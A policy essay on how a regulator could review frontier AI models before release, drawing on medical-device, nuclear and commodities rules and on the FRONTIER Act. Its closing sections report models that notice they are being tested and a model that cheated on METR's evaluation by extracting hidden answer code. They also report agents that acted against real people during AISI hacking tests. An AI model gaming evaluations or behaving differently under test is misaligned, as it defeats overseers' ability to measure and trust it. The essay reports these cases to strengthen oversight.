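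Since then the CFTC has put one type of product in a stricter tier. In May 2026 it approved Kalshi's bitcoin *perpetual*, a futures contract with no expiry date, and announced that perpetuals on other kinds of assets would need its approval, according to PolicyRisk's *CFTC Greenlights Bitcoin Contracts That Never Expire*. An AI regulator could similarly require full review for the first model with a new ability and a lighter filing for later models like it.

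Self-certification is safer for contracts than for models, because an exchange can halt trading in a bad contract and let traders close their positions. For AI, self-certification would suit updates that a developer can reverse on its own servers but would be a poor choice for downloadable weights.

### Medical devices and substantial equivalence

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. The riskiest, such as artificial heart valves, generally need premarket approval, which requires the maker to show that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials. Most medium-risk devices reach the market through a lighter route called 510(k), named after the section of the law that created it in 1976.

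Under 510(k), the maker notifies the FDA at least 90 days before sale and argues that its device is *substantially equivalent* to a *predicate*, a device already legally on the market. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also have the same technology, or the maker must show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety questions and that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The maker can't sell the device until the FDA agrees, even if the 90 days have passed.

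In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on a premarket approval and only 20 hours on the lighter 510(k) review. But the Court also pointed out that the 510(k) review checked whether a device was equivalent to an existing one, called the predicate, not whether it was safe. A device equivalent to an unsafe predicate would also be unsafe. Many of the original predicates were devices sold before 1976, which the FDA had never reviewed.

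Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen tested how well the FDA sorted devices between lighter and fuller review in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (2011). They looked up how each device had reached the market for all 113 recalls from 2005 through 2009 in which the FDA judged that the device could cause serious health problems or death. The FDA had cleared 80 of them (71%) through the lighter 510(k) review and approved 21 (19%) through the full process. Most of the rest were exempt from review. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen argued that devices whose failure could kill people should go through the full process.

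Defenders of 510(k) replied that the comparison should account for how many devices go through each route, because the FDA clears thousands a year through 510(k) and fully approves only a few dozen new ones. The law professor Ralph Hall calculated that more than 99.5% of 510(k) submissions had not led to the most serious kind of recall. A later study by Jonathan Dubin and colleagues (2021) compared 28,246 devices cleared through 510(k) between 2008 and 2017 with 310 that got full approval, and found that the fully approved devices were nearly three times as likely to be recalled.

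This doesn't show that full approval makes devices worse. Heart valves and implanted defibrillators go through the stricter process because their failures are dangerous, so we would expect more serious recalls among them. Many recalls also result from manufacturing faults that no review before sale would find. To judge whether devices were assigned to the right process, a researcher would need to know how the same devices would have done under the other one, which none of these studies can show. The base rates refute the claim that 510(k) devices are riskier on average, but they don't settle whether the 80 recalled devices should have had a deeper review.

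Stronger evidence against 510(k) comes from recalled predicates. The FDA can clear a device based on a predicate whose maker has recalled it, unless the FDA or a court has ordered that predicate off the market. Kushal Kadakia and colleagues (2023) studied 510(k) devices that had recalls of the most serious kind from 2017 through 2021. Of the 127 devices whose predicates they could identify, 56 (44%) had relied on a predicate that also had such a recall. Compared with matched controls, devices with recalled predicates had 6.4 times the risk of a serious recall.

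Some of that gap may remain because some types of device are hard to build safely, so both generations fail for the same reason. But that is also a good reason to review the second generation more closely. In 2023 the FDA proposed guidance encouraging companies to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems, though guidance doesn't bind them.

### How small changes add up

A device can serve as a predicate even if it was itself cleared by comparison with an earlier predicate. Small differences between successive devices can add up until the last has little in common with the first. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) found 95 devices in the ancestry of an artificial hip made by DePuy, going back more than five decades. The FDA had cleared the hip without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010, when data showed that about one patient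 in eight needed another operation within five years.

The nuclear rule has a milder version of the same problem, because operators compare each change with the plant as it now stands. In one of the NRC's own examples, a change raises the dose from a fuel-handling accident from 25 to 65 rem, with a limit of 300 and a ceiling of 75. Without approval, an operator may add only a tenth of the gap between the current dose and the limit. That allows 27.5 rem here, so the increase of 40 needs approval. But the operator could reach 65 without approval by making two separate changes of 20 rem each. The first is within the allowed 27.5, and the second, starting from 45, is within the allowed 25.5.

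Still, the allowance shrinks with each change. After *n* changes of the largest allowed size, 0.9ⁿ of the original margin remains. Seven such changes would use up just over half the margin, but no number of them would reach the limit. In this example, the ceiling of 75 would stop the operator much earlier.

Companies can also abuse a rule by combining changes. The NRC worried that if an operator evaluated several changes together, an improvement from one could hide a risk from another. An AI developer might pair a more capable model with a better filter and report that overall risk is unchanged. The regulator should see how each change affects risk separately, because someone may find a way around the filter.

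The FDA handles changes to devices already on sale sensibly. The maker decides whether a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and keeps its reasoning on file if it decides not to notify the FDA. But the FDA tells makers to compare the changed device with the version it last cleared, rather than the one just before the change, so small changes add up until they are large enough to need a filing.

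### Tests proposed for AI models

Anthropic (2026) proposed a two-part test in its June policy framework. A developer would have to publish a *system card*, a document describing a model's abilities, risks and tests, when it releases a model for general access in either of two cases:

1. The model is materially more capable than any the developer has released before.
2. The safeguards are materially weaker than those on an earlier model of similar or greater capability.

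The developer would apply the test separately to biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, so a model that improved only at writing poetry would not need a new card.

The part about safeguards improves on compute triggers, because a company can make a model more dangerous by removing a filter, without any training. But the developer decides what "materially" means. The baseline also rises with each release, so a series of small gains could avoid the test, much as Tamarack avoided filing with four updates of 6 points each. Anthropic's backstop is a risk report at least every six months, covering material changes since the previous report. That report also covers substantially riskier models in use inside the company, which the test for system cards leaves out, but neither document would require the developer to wait.

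OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law also calls for thresholds that determine when a developer must have a changed model evaluated again. Such thresholds will be useful only if they apply to the total change since the last evaluation.

The EU's Code of Practice has a rule close to substantial equivalence. A developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if three conditions are met. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause a serious risk. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant light tests, apart from a negligible margin of error. Finally, the developer must know of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards likely to raise the risk.

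The cap on scores makes this stricter than 510(k), since capability can't increase from one model to the next except through measurement error. The Code is less strict about which models can serve as references. A model qualifies if it has been through the full risk assessment, or if it was already on the market when the Code appeared in 2025 and there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Congress made a similar choice in 1976 when it accepted unreviewed devices as predicates. The danger is smaller for AI as long as the older models remain much weaker than new ones, because a frontier model would score too high to use them as references.

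METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might put the Code into practice. The developer would run light tests each time *effective compute* (compute adjusted for better algorithms) doubles. It would also run them after each stage of post-training and before giving a new team access, adding tools, or using the model for significant internal operations. It would do a full assessment before market release and whenever there is a material change.

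The company would also repeat the full assessment every six months for its most capable models on the market. It could skip this for a "similarly safe" model and wouldn't have to give outside evaluators access to it. This is a reasonable way to save scarce testers' time, but a developer that wrongly claims a model is "similarly safe" wouldn't have to show it to the people most likely to notice that the claim is wrong.

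### Six changes to one model

Suppose Tamarack's regulator has fully reviewed a model that scores 60 out of 100 on a test of hacking ability. To keep the example short, assume that scores in the other risk areas don't move. The rule has four tiers:

1. Record: the change doesn't touch the model, its tools or its safeguards. Tamarack logs it.
2. Self-certification: the model changes, but it scores less than 10 points above the last fully reviewed version, has equally strong safeguards and can't take any new kind of action. Tamarack files its results and proceeds the next business day.
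3. Short window: the score is still less than 10 points above that version, but the model can take a new kind of action. Tamarack waits 10 days.
4. Full review: the score is at least 10 points above the last fully reviewed version, the safeguards are weaker, or Tamarack plans a new training run. Tamarack waits 30 days.

Over a year, Tamarack makes these changes in order:

| Change | New score | Rise since last full review | Tier |
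|---|---|---|---|
| Fix for a billing bug | 60 | 0 | Record |
| Connection that lets the model run commands on customers' servers | 64 | 4 | Short window |
| First small training update | 67 | 7 | Self-certification |
| Second small training update | 70 | 10 | Full review |
| Large gain from post-training | 84 | 14 | Full review |
| New training run | None yet | Unknown | Full review of the plan |

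The billing bug is easy to classify, but calling a change a bug fix shouldn't decide its review tier. If Tamarack fixed a "bug" that made the model refuse too many chemistry questions, it would be changing a safeguard, and it would have to test whether the model had also become more willing to help with weapons.

Connecting the model to servers requires no training, and the score rises only because Tamarack tests the model with the new tool attached. The short window applies mainly because the model can now damage a customer's systems directly, where before it could only write code for a person to run. The nuclear rule likewise requires approval for a change that makes a different type of accident possible, even if known accidents are no more likely than before.

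The second small update adds only 3 points to the version on sale, but it is the third small rise in a row, and the three total 10 points. Because the rule counts cumulative change, the regulator reviews the model. The baseline then moves to 70, so the later post-training gain counts as 14 points instead of 24.

Only a full review should move the baseline. If the 10-day review of the server connection had moved it to 64, the second update would have been 6 points higher and Tamarack could have certified it. A chain of light reviews would then have replaced the full one, as happened with DePuy's hip implant.

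The new training run goes through two windows, one for the plan and one for the finished model before release. A rule could exempt small experimental runs to keep filings down.

Tamarack would still have some room to cheat. If the test has an error of 2 points, the company could run it five times and file the lowest result. The rule should require it to file every run and to get the regulator's agreement before changing the test. To help catch risks that the test doesn't measure, the regulator could also fully review the version on sale at a fixed interval, for example every six months, whatever its score.

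The regulator can also approve some changes in advance. Since 2022, American law has let the maker of a medical device include a plan for future changes in its application. The plan sets out what the maker may change and how it will test the result. If the FDA approves the plan, changes within it need no new filing. The FDA has encouraged this for devices that use AI, since their makers often want to retrain them. A frontier developer could use such a plan for routine updates, but it probably couldn't describe a large jump in ability well enough for the plan to cover it.

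The regulator would also have to check some of the changes that Tamarack put in the lighter tiers. Suppose Tamarack makes 200 such changes in a year and sorts four of them wrongly. If the regulator picks 10 at random, it has about a 19% chance of picking any of those four. It would do better to choose changes that came close to the 10-point line or involved new tools. It would also need to rerun some of the tests itself, because a paperwork review can miss problems. The NRC's inspectors picked the steam generators at San Onofre for review and found nothing wrong with the paperwork.

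## Grounds for objecting, stop orders and appeals

When a full review finds a problem, the regulator needs legal grounds to stop the release. The law has to specify what must be proved, who must prove it, whether the regulator can order a stop itself or must sue, and how long the order lasts.

### What the regulator has to show

A law can let the regulator object because a model has done harm, because it poses a significant risk, or because the developer has supplied too little evidence to judge. Suppose Tamarack, the invented developer, has filed a notice and the law allows only one of these grounds. The regulator's power to object on day 20 then depends on what its testers have found.

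| What the testers know | Law requires proven harm | Law requires significant risk | Law requires missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers can get the model to attack a water utility by rewording the request | No | Yes | No |
| Only the unguarded version will do it | No | Probably not, unless Tamarack plans to publish the weights | Only if the tests of the safeguards were too short |
| Tamarack never supplied the unguarded version | No | No | Yes |

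Proven harm is almost useless as a ground for objecting before release, because the model has hardly had a chance to harm anyone. That ground suits stop orders against models already in use.

"Significant risk" is vaguer, but American courts have worked with it for decades. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a strict workplace limit on benzene, which causes leukemia, because the government had not found that existing exposure posed a significant risk. Under the lead opinion's rough markers, a one-in-a-billion chance of death clearly would not count as significant, but a reasonable person might well think a one-in-a-thousand chance did. An AI regulator will rarely have numbers that good, because nobody has a count of past deaths to extrapolate from.

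Missing evidence is the easiest ground to prove, and the FDA can put a drug trial on hold for this reason alone. It is also easy to abuse, because an official can always ask for one more test. Publishing the list of required tests in advance would limit this abuse.

The burden of proof matters most when the tests are inconclusive, because whoever bears it then loses. The argument for putting it on the developer, as with default-hold, is that the developer knows most about the model. But the government is using force, and a company can't easily prove that its product will never help anyone do something terrible. The burden can be split, so that the developer must supply the evidence and the agency must persuade a judge that it justifies an order.

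The wording of the standard can matter more than who bears the burden of proof. Suppose testers put the chance that a model could help terrorists build a working weapon at 5%. An agency that must prove the model is more likely than not to be dangerous will lose. If it only has to prove that the model poses a significant risk, it can win on the same evidence. In the earlier comparison of defaults, holding was the better choice once the chance of danger passed about 0.1%, so a law that set the bar at 50% would let through many models that would be better held.

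### Orders under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill has no waiting period. A developer must publish a report on a new model before or when it deploys the model, and the Commerce Secretary can intervene at any point, including during training.

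The Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Suppose the Secretary issues a provisional order against Tamarack on day 20. This would require only a preliminary determination, but Tamarack would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too imminent. The order would expire after 45 days, on day 65. A final order would require the full written finding and last another 90 days, until day 155. The Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding.

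Each order must state its basis, its restrictions and the conditions for ending it, so that Tamarack knows what it has to do. The Secretary must lift the order once Tamarack meets those conditions or the risk passes.

The expiry dates protect a company from a forgotten order, but they also make a stop order a kind of default-proceed, since the model can go back on sale if the Secretary does nothing. Some problems take a long time to fix. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 616 days after two crashes killed 346 people. On the FRONTIER Act's schedule, a grounding that long would have required a provisional order and seven final ones, each with a new finding.

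The definition of "imminent" may decide most cases. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. An imminent catastrophic risk is one that is "present or impending."

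This could mean either that the risk must already exist or that the catastrophe must be near. Under the first reading, a model that could help with a weapon qualifies as soon as it exists, even if years pass before anyone tries to use it that way. Under the second, the Secretary would need evidence of something like an actual plot or an escape in progress, and a worrying test result wouldn't be enough. The definition fits the first reading better, but that reading leaves the word "imminent" with almost no meaning, as a developer's lawyers would point out. Judges would decide the question themselves, because the Supreme Court told them in 2024 to stop deferring to agencies on what a statute means.

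Tamarack could ask for an expedited hearing within the department, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Only the federal district court in Washington could review the result, with an appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The summary gives no deadline for the hearing, but aviation law sets deadlines in a similar case. When the FAA suspends a pilot's or airline's certificate in an emergency, the National Transportation Safety Board has five days to rule on whether the emergency is real and 60 days to decide the whole appeal. Without such deadlines, a 45-day order could expire before anyone had ruled on it.

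The Secretary may also find the burden hard to meet. The Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), a generally friendly critique of the July bill, objects that the bill grants no power to investigate, so the department can't issue subpoenas or demand documents. The Secretary also doesn't have to act on a warning. The only automatic warning comes from the independent verification organizations that the largest developers (roughly five, by the Canary Institute's count) must hire, which have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary. The Secretary can stop other developers' models too, but may never learn of a reason to do so.

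A company that broke an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in about $82 million a day, so it might treat a single fine as a business expense. The threat of prosecution for willful violations is probably the stronger deterrent.

A rival bipartisan bill would let Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems deemed capable of causing "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The bill's sponsors cited the incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Capability would be much easier to prove than imminence because a laboratory test can show it, but this looser standard could also cover many models that are dangerous only in the wrong hands.

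Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, 2026, and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The July bill would have overridden state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including California's SB 53. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place and that Obernolte has not formally joined it, although Trahan is still talking to him. The revised bill keeps the government's power to block dangerous models. The time limits and burden of proof described here come from the July bill.

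### Anthropic's menu of powers and limits

Anthropic sells the kind of model that these orders would stop, so it has an interest in limiting them. Its June 2026 framework nevertheless offers legislators a set of options for blocking or deterring dangerous releases, which they can combine. In its main option, an agency reads the developer's reports and those of independent evaluators, and can act if it finds one of four violations:

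1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job well.
4. The developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite their safeguards.

An agency could prove most of these violations from paperwork, for example by showing that a report is missing, without having to prove what a model might do. The last violation is about danger itself, but it applies to models "as deployed", so it would often come too late to stop the model that caused the concern.

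The agency could then seek fines, or a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation. In extreme cases it could also make the developer restrict a model already in use. The ban would put pressure on a company whose next model is nearly ready, but the dangerous model it has already released could stay on sale in the meantime.

Anthropic also lists ways to keep the agency from overreaching. One is to make it sue for every remedy, as the merger agencies must, so that one official can't block a product launch alone. But a lawsuit takes time, and the company may release its product while the agency prepares its case. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, usually for up to 14 days, so the delay can be short if the agency already has its evidence. Anthropic suggests fast-tracked lawsuits for imminent catastrophic risks, or provisional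 remedies that lapse after a set period unless a court upholds them.

A more restrictive option, which the framework calls "cabined discretion", would let the agency object only on the basis of the four violations, not its own assessment of risk. This would protect companies from officials who hold a grudge or favor a fashionable theory of catastrophe. But suppose government testers find on day 19 that Tamarack's model will attack a water utility, and the independent evaluator has already found the risk acceptable. Tamarack has filed its reports and the evaluator was qualified, so the agency can't object based on its testers' finding, which defeats much of the purpose of having testers. It would have to persuade the evaluator to change the report, or argue that missing the flaw shows the evaluator had too little time.

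The restriction also makes the choice of evaluator very important. Anthropic admits that developers may look for a lenient one, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. The restriction would be better if it let the agency act on its own test results, as long as another laboratory could reproduce them.

Under the framework's last safeguard, the agency would hold models of equivalent capability to the same standard and give developers a fast appeal. Using the same standard stops the government from punishing one company for something it forgives in another, but it could also make an early mistake hard to correct. If the agency has let a rival's comparable model through and later learns that both models are dangerous, Tamarack will argue that it deserves the same treatment. The agency would have to act against both companies, and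 it can't do much about the rival's model if the weights are already published.

### Arbitrary or political use

Officials who can stop a product worth billions can use that power to reward friends and punish critics. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that Commerce has already used a different power, export controls, against a single developer. In June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter requiring export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around their safeguards. The safety concern may have been sound, but this kind of letter goes to one company without public rulemaking, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual process for challenging them in court.

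One reply is that a statute would improve on what exists. The administration has not published its framework for reviewing models (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*), so a company can't easily show that officials have departed from it. An order under the FRONTIER Act would at least come with written reasons, an expiry date and a copy to Congress. The July bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, and the Canary Institute notes that this would bind even the president. But an official who gave a different reason, such as export control, could argue that the clause doesn't apply.

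Courts can also block decisions when officials hide their real motives. In 2019 the Supreme Court stopped the Commerce Secretary from adding a citizenship question to the census because the reason he gave was contrived. A developer that received a stop order after criticizing the president could cite that case. Challenging the science behind the order would be harder. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Court told judges to be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science, and predictions about what a new model might do fit that description well.

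Favoring a company is harder to challenge in court than punishing one. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts have generally refused to review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. If the Secretary stops Tamarack's model but ignores a friendly company's equally dangerous one, Tamarack can point to the difference in its own appeal. If no other company is under an order, there may be no one who can sue. Requiring the Secretary to publish reasons for declining a verification organization's referral would expose some of these cases.

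Congress could once give such powers to an independent commission whose members the president couldn't fire at will. The Canary Institute notes that a Supreme Court decision in June 2026 ended removal protections for agency officials. Congress can no longer rely on the independence of whoever signs the order, so limits on the order itself are more valuable.

### Whether a stop order restrains speech

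Developers could also argue that software is speech and that barring its release is a *prior restraint*, a government ban on speech before it is published. American courts are more hostile to prior restraints than to almost any other limit on expression. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not require a license to export encryption source code. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its export rules before the rehearing.

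The judges in *Bernstein* relied on the fact that programmers read and write source code to exchange ideas, which nobody does with a file of billions of weights. A model's answers look much more like speech, and customers may have a right to receive them, but the law is unsettled. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide was not prepared to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech.

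Even if a model counts as speech, the government can regulate what software does. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The court accepted that the code was speech, but found that the order targeted the code's function. A regulator that stops a model because it can break into computers on its own has a similar argument. That argument would be much weaker if the regulator objected to political views in the model's output.

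Weapons advice falls in between, because the information itself is dangerous. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court closely scrutinized a ban on giving expert advice to terrorist groups because the ban applied to speech, but upheld it. A regulator could therefore win with strong evidence that a model gives real help with a weapon. A judge would probably demand better evidence for this than for an objection about autonomous hacking.

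The procedure for objecting matters as well as the reason. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that censored films, the Supreme Court held that a censor must bear the burden of proof, can hold a film back only for a short fixed period before a court rules, and must itself go to court. The FRONTIER Act would meet some of these conditions, since the Secretary has the burden of proof and the order has an end date, but the developer has to seek review. Forty-five days is also long by comparison. In 1971 the Court gave customs officers 14 days to go to court after seizing allegedly obscene pictures. Anthropic's court-enforcement option comes much closer to meeting the *Freedman* conditions.

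A government lawyer would answer that *Freedman* is about censorship, and that the Court has not required the same procedure for permits unrelated to speech. This seems right for most stop orders. Still, a legislature could make the agency ask a judge to confirm each order within 14 days. This requirement would add little burden and remove a good part of the constitutional risk.

The duty to file a notice might be more vulnerable in court than the stop order. The Canary Institute warns that courts could follow the NetChoice cases and strike down the FRONTIER Act's transparency sections. NetChoice is a technology trade group that has challenged many internet laws on free-speech grounds. In 2024 an appeals court blocked California from making social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. Test results are more factual than those reports, so a law that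 requires measurements should be safer than one that requires companies to give their opinions about risk. A confidential filing to a regulator would also be easier to defend than compulsory publication.

### Why an objection can come too late

If Tamarack's regulator wrongly objects on day 20, a court can lift the stop order or the order expires, and Tamarack releases the model some weeks late. If the regulator misses a problem until day 35, it can still order Tamarack to switch off the model if it runs on the company's own servers.

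An order issued after the weights are public could stop Tamarack from posting them again or helping people use them, but it couldn't recall the copies, and some users would train away the safeguards. In May 2013, for example, a group called Defense Distributed posted plans for a 3D-printed pistol. Within days, the State Department ordered the group to remove the files, but people had already downloaded them more than 100,000 times, and copies remained on other sites.

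The group sued on free-speech grounds and asked for permission to publish while the case went on. A federal appeals court refused in 2016, reasoning that a delay would harm the group only temporarily if it eventually won, while releasing the files could permanently harm national security even if the government eventually won. The same reasoning would help an AI regulator defend an order against publishing weights, but would help much less with an order against a hosted service.

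The July FRONTIER Act lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" that can require a new risk assessment. But the developer may publish its report at the moment of deployment, so the Secretary could learn about the release after people have already downloaded the weights. A short waiting period just for weight releases would fix this without delaying developers who sell access through their own servers.

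Appeals need the same distinction between hosted models and published weights. Suppose a judge suspends the order against Tamarack on day 40 and a higher court restores it on day 60. If Tamarack has been running the model on its own servers, it switches the model off after the public has faced 20 days of risk. If it published the weights on day 41, the restored order can prevent almost nothing. A law could let judges suspend orders against hosted models in the usual way but keep a ban on publishing weights in force until the appeal ends. The developer would then bear the whole burden of a slow appeal, so the courts should have a deadline too.

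## What reviewers can find out before the deadline

A regulator can object in time only if its testers find the problem while the window is open. In the Tamarack example, testers got the unguarded model to break into a water utility's software on day 17 of the 30-day window. Real testers have often had much less time than that, and some recent models can distinguish a test from ordinary use.

### Inside a pre-release evaluation

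Developers do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, automated AI research, alignment and the safeguards. On weapons, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. METR, an outside organization, tested the model's research abilities, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's.

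The fastest tests are benchmarks, sets of tasks that a computer can run and mark, while trials with people take longer. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic gave scientists 16 hours to work on hard research problems with the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results. Of the 16 people working on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they couldn't have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that the reports would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model is below the company's next danger threshold for biology, but complains that outsiders don't know what score would have crossed it.

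A regulator could rerun the benchmarks in days. To repeat the trial, it would need to have the scientists and graders ready before the notice arrived.

Testers also need the right kind of access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels:

- Black-box: testers send the model requests and read its answers, sometimes along with its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes down before answering.
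- Grey-box: testers also see some of the internals, such as the probability of each possible next token, and can train the model further on their own data.
- White-box: testers can examine and alter everything inside the model.

When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, OpenAI supplied the final version, a version without guardrails, the unedited chain of thought, and answers to a questionnaire. That was generous by industry standards, but METR had only black-box access to the model itself.

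Deeper access can make up for some lost time. A tester who can see token probabilities can estimate how likely a dangerous answer is without asking the same question thousands of times. But Charnock and colleagues warn that one kind of access doesn't replace another, because a hidden backdoor may be very hard to find from outside however long the testers look. Developers worry that deeper access will leak trade secrets or even the weights. They can reduce that risk by keeping the weights on company servers and letting testers work through those.

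### Days instead of weeks

The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. That is four weeks, or nearly all of a 30-day window. Outside testers have usually had less, according to miclchen's list of published testing times in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. In the table, AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI's British counterpart.

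| Model | Release | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of attempts to break the safeguards |
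| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The list is a rough guide, since an AI model did much of the research and a person only spot-checked the entries. Developers also don't disclose testing times for many models. But testers describe the same problem. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that some of them were getting days instead of the weeks they used to get. Several groups often had to share one connection with a usage cap, so they ran out of requests before they could finish a large test.

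Charnock and colleagues judge that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious weaknesses. They can run existing benchmarks and try known tricks, but they rarely have time to design a new test, repair one that breaks or repeat one that gives a strange result. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release. It declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted to run would have taken too long to develop.

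A legal window would help with this. Thirty days is longer than any period in the table, and a company couldn't shorten it to meet a launch date. The law could also guarantee access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers depend on the companies' goodwill and "have to stay on their good side". In September 2026, for example, Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Later that month, reports said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would give AISI their new models (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). AISI did test a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 that autumn.

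More time helps reviewers little if they lack access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo has spent four months on a pilot assessment at OpenAI but says the company narrowed its access, which may prevent a definite finding.

The model can also change while the testers work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI couldn't properly test whether the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that it did. A rule that gives testers four weeks should therefore limit what the developer may change in that time, or require a short retest of any changes.

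Sometimes the testers cause the delay. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during one of its hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute then paused its highest-risk hacking tests while it tightened internet access and added live monitoring. AISI was ready to resume most of its testing by October 1. If it had been working to a 30-day legal window, a model filed at the start of the pause could have gone on sale without the paused tests.

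Even a perfect test of the finished model would come too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face hack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose testers run the same scenario *n* times and the model never does anything dangerous. If its true rate of dangerous behavior is *p*, the chance of seeing nothing is

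(1 − *p*)ⁿ

For large *n*, the chance that all *n* test runs are clean falls to 5% when the rate of dangerous acts, *p*, is about 3/*n*. So after 300 clean runs, the testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. To get the limit down to 0.1%, they need about 3,000 clean runs. Even then, the model could act dangerously up to 1,000 times a day if customers put it in the tested situation a million times daily.

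Computers can do many runs at once, so the number of days matters less here than the usage cap and the work of reading the results. IFP, a think tank that has estimated the cost of CAISI's work in detail, notes that evaluators have to read through hundreds of pages of written reasoning to see whether a model really failed or the question was faulty. If checking a run takes a person ten minutes, 3,000 runs take 500 hours, or about three weeks for a team of four. Other AI models can do a first reading, but then the result depends on how well they catch what a person would.

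The formula also assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would with customers. For recent models, that is a shaky assumption.

### Models that notice the test

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how a model's conduct can ruin a measurement. METR wanted to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it can complete half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in this way. On one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate then depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

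| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement, but it still concluded from other OpenAI benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model fell short of OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That conclusion may well be right, but a regulator defending an objection in court would want stronger evidence. The problem has persisted, and the full title of a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

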